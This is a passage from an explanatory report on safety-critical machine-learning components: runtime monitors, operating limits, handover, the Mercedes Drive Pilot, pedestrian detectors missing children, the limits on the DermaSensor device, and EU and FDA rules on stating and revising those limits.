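Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and raise some false alarms, because a model can be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much this matters for a component that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They combined three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and angles against the stated limits, the second checked the same four image properties as DLR's monitor, and the third compared values inside the model with those from correct detections during training.

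The monitors were tested on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways. The model made an error in 20.2% of the images. The figures below are per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Images refused | Of these, model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 205 | 46 (22%) |
| Image properties | 191 | 41 (21%) |
| Values inside the model | 106 | 40 (38%) |
| All three | 408 | 97 (24%) |

Together, the monitors caught 97 of the 202 errors, or about half. But they also rejected 311 images that the model had handled correctly. Rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82 errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The model was wrong on 18% of the 592 images they accepted.

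The check on position and angles was much less effective at separating good results from bad ones here than the limits were in DLR's flight test. One possible reason is that DLR deliberately flew far outside its limits. The check should not count as a way of catching errors, but it still has a purpose, because the developers have evidence only for conditions within the limits and the safety case cannot rely on correct answers outside them.

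Dario and colleagues then degraded the images. In the heaviest of three levels of fog, the image-property check refused 95% of the images, although the model was right on 71%. At the middle level of a frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 39% of the images, and the check caught less than a sixth of those errors. Only the check on values inside the model did clearly better than chance on the normal images, and it caught relatively few errors in the degraded ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that these checks currently refuse too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

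### The limits of Mercedes Drive Pilot

Strict limits on use can make a product unsellable. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot drove a car on motorways while the driver looked away from the road, which engineers call Level 3 automation. It went on sale in the United States in late 2023, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The news aggregator Particle.news lists the conditions it required: mapped motorways in places such as Germany, California and Nevada, daylight, clear weather, readable lane markings and often a vehicle ahead to follow. A monitor can check all of these, which is probably one reason Mercedes chose them.

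Drive Pilot originally worked only up to 60 km/h, so on a motorway it was mainly useful in traffic jams. Mercedes later raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h. In June 2025 Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) announced a software update that made the system available in more situations, including some construction zones. S&P Global (2026) describes Drive Pilot as still constrained by conditions and geography after the speed increase.

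Such limits multiply, so together they can allow much less driving than each one suggests. Suppose that a driver covers 40% of her distance on approved motorways, 75% of that by day and 85% of that in dry weather. That leaves about 26% of her driving. If the system works only up to 60 km/h, and she drives that slowly for a tenth of the remaining distance, she can use it for 2.6% of her total distance. If raising the system's limit to 95 km/h increases the tenth to four tenths, she can use it for 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how a large improvement in one condition can still leave most driving outside the limits.

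In January 2026 Mercedes paused Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, and left it out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon. A company spokesman said the benefit to customers was narrow and the development costs were high, according to Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*. Internet Info Agency (2026) also lists limited demand and technical constraints, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* mentions changes among suppliers. None of these reasons is a safety failure. BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year. Its head of development sees too little demand to make such systems profitable, according to S&P Global.

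Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was still working on Level 3, with a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In the meantime it offers a system that also works in cities but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. Mercedes has therefore widened the operating conditions by promising less within them and relying on the driver to handle everything the system misses.

### Handing over at the limit

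When a system reaches a limit, somebody or something has to take over, and that takes time. A driver who has been watching a film may need ten seconds to understand the traffic and take the wheel. At 95 km/h the car travels 264 metres in that time, and at 130 km/h it travels 361 metres.

A car can calculate in advance when it will reach the end of the mapped motorway or when the sun will set, and ask the driver to take over early. But heavy rain can start within seconds, so the car has to keep driving in it until the driver is ready. The developers therefore need evidence that the component works for at least ten seconds after conditions pass the limit at which the handover starts. For example, if tests support its use down to a visibility of 200 metres, the car could ask the driver to take over at 300 metres.

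The system also needs a plan for when the person does not respond. Drive Pilot brought the car to a controlled stop with its hazard lights flashing, according to the blog Safe Self Drive. An air taxi cannot stop in its lane, but Torens and colleagues suggest it could hover and check again, fly to another landing site or ask a pilot for help. Each option must stay available for as long as the problem lasts, but a hovering aircraft eventually runs out of power.

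DLR's prototype leaves the decision to a pilot. A warning light comes on when an image is outside the limits, and a counter shows how many such images there have been in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot also always receives the camera image and can look for people in it. The team has not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. Torens and colleagues recommend several warning levels before the final limit, so that the pilot has time to prepare.

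An aircraft flying at almost exactly 50 metres could cross its height limit several times a minute, switching the component's results between trusted and untrusted each time. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the component switches off above 50 metres and on again only below 45. The requirement should specify both numbers, and whether the component may switch itself back on or must wait for the pilot.

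## Judging whether an exclusion is acceptable, and revising it

A monitor can enforce a limit, but a person has to judge whether the limit is acceptable. This is usually a reviewer who did not build the component, such as a safety assessor, regulator or buyer. The reviewer should ask the questions below in order, because the later answers tell the reviewer little if the developers chose the limit to suit their results.

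| Question | Convincing answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the boundary independent of the model's output? | A tester can sort cases into covered and excluded with the component switched off. | The text uses words such as "visible", or a minimum confidence score. |
| Did the developers fix it before the final test? | A dated document contains the boundary. | The boundary first appears in the test report. |
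| Did they use fresh data after moving it? | They tested new cases on both sides. | They recalculated the old results without the excluded cases. |
| How much harm lies outside it? | The developers give the excluded share, by number of cases and by damage. | They give only the detection rate for covered cases. |
| Who deals with that harm? | A fallback has a measured detection rate for the excluded cases, or a named person accepts the risk. | "The operator remains responsible." |
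| Will users foreseeably cross it? | Trials with ordinary users show that they stay within it, or a monitor stops them. | The only safeguard is a warning in the manual. |

Labels can also make a boundary circular. York's wildfire project, for example, used the same rules to define a covered fire and to label the test images.

People often cross a boundary by mistake. A driver whose system has worked for half an hour in thickening fog will probably not switch it off when visibility falls to 200 metres. The FDA reminded hospitals that stroke software might not check every artery. If users are likely to cross the boundary, the developers should also test the component beyond it and describe in the safety case what happens there.

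The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, because good agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are valid. A team that has not seen the test results has no reason to exclude the cases that one model misses. But agreement is weaker evidence if the teams share an assumption, for example that reflective clothing makes a pedestrian easy to detect.

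### Exclusions drawn around failures

One objection to narrower requirements is that a developer can make any model pass by excluding whatever it gets wrong. Suppose a detector has to find 95% of pedestrians and produces these results.

| Pedestrians | Number | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in full view | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Adults partly hidden | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Children | 100 | 60 | 60% |
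| All | 1,000 | 934 | 93.4% |

The detector misses 66 of 1,000 pedestrians, 40 of them children, and fails the requirement. If the developers then exclude the 100 children, it detects 874 of the remaining 900 pedestrians, or 97.1%, and passes. It still misses the same 66 people, but 40 of those misses are now left out of the calculation.

Excluding classes can raise the measured detection rate even if those classes are no harder than the others. Suppose a detector has a true detection rate of 90% for every class of pedestrian, and the developers test it on 20 classes with 50 cases in each. By chance, some classes will score 84% and others 96%. If the developers exclude the ten lowest-scoring classes, the other ten will average about 93%, but the rate will fall to 90% on new cases from those ten. Developers who move a boundary after a test therefore need to retest on fresh data.

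The best reply to the objection is that a narrow claim can be true and useful. Engineers who know that the detector finds 97% of adults but only 60% of children can add another sensor or make the car drive slowly near schools. If the detector had found 16 more adults, it would have passed the broad requirement without anyone learning that it finds children less reliably.

This reply works only if the developers publish the excluded share (here 10%) and the overall rate (93.4%) alongside the 97.1%, and confirm the results on new cases. A reviewer should also ask what changed in the car when the requirement changed, because new wording alone does not make anyone safer.

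The National Academies conclude that learned components must maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. This requirement would stop a developer from using an average to hide poor accuracy on children, but the developer could still meet it by narrowing the operating conditions to exclude children.

### Pedestrian detectors and children

The 60% figure is invented, but real detectors have a similar weakness. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight published detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two people labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. All eight detectors missed a significantly larger share of children than of adults. The table shows the results for four detectors and the average for all eight.

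| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

The more accurate detectors in the table miss fewer children, but the ratio of their miss rate for children to that for adults is higher. Faster RCNN was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. The overall miss rate barely reflects this difference, because only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. Faster RCNN missed about 5.9% of all labeled people, and excluding the children would lower that only to 5.2%.

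Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children partly because children look smaller in the image. Their study also left out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall, so size affected which children it counted. With the camera from the earlier example, which has about 38 pixels per degree, an adult 1.7 metres tall reaches 50 pixels at 75 metres, but a child 1.1 metres tall reaches it only at 48 metres. A requirement that covered "pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall" would therefore exclude this child, but not the adult, between 48 and 75 metres. Readers could easily miss this difference. Stating the limit in metres, with a separate rate for children, avoids the problem.

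The same study found little difference by skin tone. On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned people and 29.7% of dark-skinned people. Three of the eight showed a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. These figures come from one US dataset with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so they do not rule out a problem in other places or with other detectors. At night, the detectors missed a larger share of women than men (36.6% against 33.2%), but there was almost no difference by day. A reviewer should therefore ask for results by group within each lighting condition.

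The eight detectors date from 2021 or earlier, so their miss rates do not apply to cars on sale today. For example, all six cars in ADAC's tests recognised a child in dark clothing.

Excluding children from the detection requirement for a self-driving car on ordinary streets is unacceptable, even if the label discloses the exclusion. The children will never read the label, and the car's owner cannot keep them off the road. The developers would have to improve the detector, add a fallback or restrict the car to roads where children are very unlikely to be, such as motorways.

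### A skin-cancer device with limits by age, skin type and body site

A label can do more good when the user controls which cases the device receives. DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious patch of skin. It shines pulses of light on the patch, and a learned component analyses the reflected light at 47 wavelengths. The device then displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". In the main study, which included 1,579 patches, it detected 95.5% of the cancers but returned "Monitor" for only 20.7% of the harmless patches.

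Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* reproduces the FDA's summary of the device, which the agency authorised in January 2024. Doctors may use it only on patients aged 40 and above. The manufacturer has not tested it on palms, soles, ears or genitals, under nails, or within a centimetre of the eye. DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) adds practical limits, such as a minimum patch size of 2.5 millimetres so that the device's tip fits. A doctor can check all of these limits before using the device.

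The limit on skin type is less strict. Dermatologists use a scale from type I, pale skin that always burns, to type VI, deeply pigmented skin that never burns. There is less evidence on how well DermaSensor detects melanoma in types IV to VI, so the label advises doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer these patients for a suspicious pigmented patch. Of the 700 patients in the training data with a recorded skin type, only 57 had types IV to VI, including three with type VI.

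Although the limits on body site do not mention skin colour, they also affect people with dark skin more than others. Melanoma in these patients is often on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, all of which the label excludes. Someone who checked only the limit on skin type would underestimate how much the label's exclusions affect them.

A strong argument for the label is that it prevents false reassurance. If the device worked badly on dark skin, a doctor who saw a "Monitor" result might not refer a patient they would otherwise have sent to a specialist. The label also distinguishes what is untested from what is known to fail.

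But an exclusion can deny people a device that would have helped them. In one study, doctors caught 82.0% of skin cancers on their own and 91.4% with the device. If people under 40 would gain as much, excluding them means doctors would miss about 94 more of every 1,000 skin cancers in that group. Patients with dark skin may have even more to gain. Medical Device Network's *DermaSensor's skin cancer detection device works on different skin tones* reports that people of colour are usually diagnosed with skin cancer at a later stage, and cites an estimate that five-year survival from melanoma is 24% lower for Black patients than for white ones.

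Which argument is stronger depends on how well the device works in the excluded group, and only more data can establish that. DermaSensor reports similar detection rates for all skin types, but that result combines three kinds of cancer, so the rates for melanoma alone could still differ. By the reasoning of the 59-case test, the device would have to detect 29 melanomas without a miss to show a detection rate of at least 90%. Those cases are hard to collect in groups where melanoma is rare, and a manufacturer that has already excluded a group has less reason to try. The FDA therefore required further testing after the launch in groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies, according to The Hospitalist. Reviewers of other systems can similarly accept an exclusion only until a fixed date, by which the developers must have tested the group.

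### Legal duties to state limits

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions that describe the system's limits. The instructions must state its intended purpose, its level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on.

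No provider has to comply yet. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days beforehand. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The second date applies to medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Cars and aircraft have their own EU rules, so Article 13 does not apply to them directly.

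The US FDA's general advice on labels for AI-enabled devices is still a draft, published in January 2025. It recommends that labels describe the development data, performance in subgroups and known limitations. The final version was still on the FDA's list of planned guidance in February 2026, and even that version will not be legally binding.

The FDA has binding rules for some products. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) covers software that helps dermatologists assess suspicious skin. The software must detect at least 90% of the cancers most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can give a clinical reason for a lower rate. The manufacturer must also test it across ages, body sites and skin types. DermaSensor comes under a separate regulation because its users are not dermatologists.

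| | EU AI Act, Article 13 | FDA draft guidance | FDA order on skin software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Advice only | Binding since April 2026 |
| Groups within the intended use | Performance, where appropriate | Performance in subgroups | Performance in every clinically relevant subgroup |
| Groups outside it | Only as a foreseeable risk | Known limitations | Any group for whom the device may not work as expected or lacks validation |

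The last row matters most for exclusions. Under Article 13, a provider that excludes children from the intended use no longer has to report performance for children, although it must still warn of foreseeable risks to them. Under the FDA order, the manufacturer must name the group on the label.

Naming a group does not produce the missing evidence. The order normally also requires studies after launch, partly to gather data on groups with few patients in the earlier tests. The FDA expects to approve the study plan within 90 days of clearing the device. It expects the manufacturer to enrol the last patient within the next 36 months, and the final report to follow three months after the study ends. A group could therefore wait about three and a half years for an answer. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel wanted more information on real-world use before the agency relaxed its approval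 process for these devices. The FDA disagreed, arguing that the existing evidence was sufficient and that easier approval would give more patients access.

### Moving the boundary after an incident or an update

Developers should review the boundary whenever they retrain the model, change a sensor or learn of a serious miss. They need little evidence to narrow it, but much more to widen it. Suppose a carmaker learns from a test like ADAC's that its emergency braking does not stop for builders in reflective workwear. The carmaker could respond as follows.

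1. Warn drivers immediately and record the workwear as a suspected exclusion. One credible failure is enough, because waiting for a full test would leave people at risk.
2. Decide who deals with these cases in the meantime. The driver can watch for builders, but cannot avoid every roadworks at night, so this should be a temporary solution.
3. Test vests, jackets and strips in different positions to find out how far the weakness extends.
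4. Retrain the model or change the sensor, then test the new version on reflective clothing that nobody used for training.
5. Retest the classes that the requirement already covered.
6. Move the workwear to the covered cases, and publish the new detection rate, covered share and version number. Update the monitor and the fallback to match.

A developer who wants to extend a system to new conditions, rather than respond to an incident, can start at the fourth step. Either way, a separate team should collect the test cases, as the National Academies recommend. They also expect any system in an open environment to go through this cycle repeatedly, because it will keep encountering things that were not in its training data.

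### Retesting the classes already covered

Retraining can improve detection of one class and worsen detection of another. Running both versions on the same cases is a quick way to check for this. Suppose the old version detects 950 of 1,000 covered pedestrians and the new one detects 958. The new version may detect 20 people the old one missed and miss 12 the old one detected. If nine of those 12 are on crutches, the new version has a new weak class that the higher overall detection rate doesn't show.

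Each class still needs its own test in addition to this comparison, and those tests have to be larger than one might expect. The improved wildfire requirement has 12 classes, and the test for each uses 59 fires and allows no misses. A component with a true detection rate of 99% in every class passes any one of these tests 55% of the time, but passes all 12 less than once in 1,000 attempts. The developers would have to reject almost every good update, and they would be tempted to repeat failed tests until they passed.

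A test that uses 208 fires per class and allows up to five misses is just as strict on a component whose true rate is below 95%. The component with a rate of 99% now passes all 12 tests 79% of the time. But each update needs 2,496 fires, and the developers cannot keep reusing the same ones, because over several versions they would adapt the model to those fires.

### Change plans approved in advance

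The FDA allows manufacturers to agree on such tests with the agency before an update exists. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its intended changes, how it will test them and their possible risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective, and that the plan includes requirements for performance and for labelling or notifying users. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on what to put in a plan is not binding.

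For example, a manufacturer of stroke software could plan to retrain its model every year. The plan could require a minimum detection rate for each artery on the label, measured on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the new version fell short for one artery, the manufacturer would have to keep the old version in use. The manufacturer would commit to these rates before it had any results, so it could not lower them to let a disappointing update pass, or quietly drop the artery from the label.

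Even with a plan, a manufacturer cannot freely widen the boundary. The FDA requires a new submission for a major change in a device's intended use. It also expects most changes to the learned algorithm in dermatologists' skin software to need one, unless a plan covers them. DermaSensor's minimum age of 40 is part of its authorised use, so lowering it to 30 would probably require a new submission with evidence from patients in their thirties. The training data included 81 patients aged 20 to 39, but the manufacturer would need to test the device on new patients.
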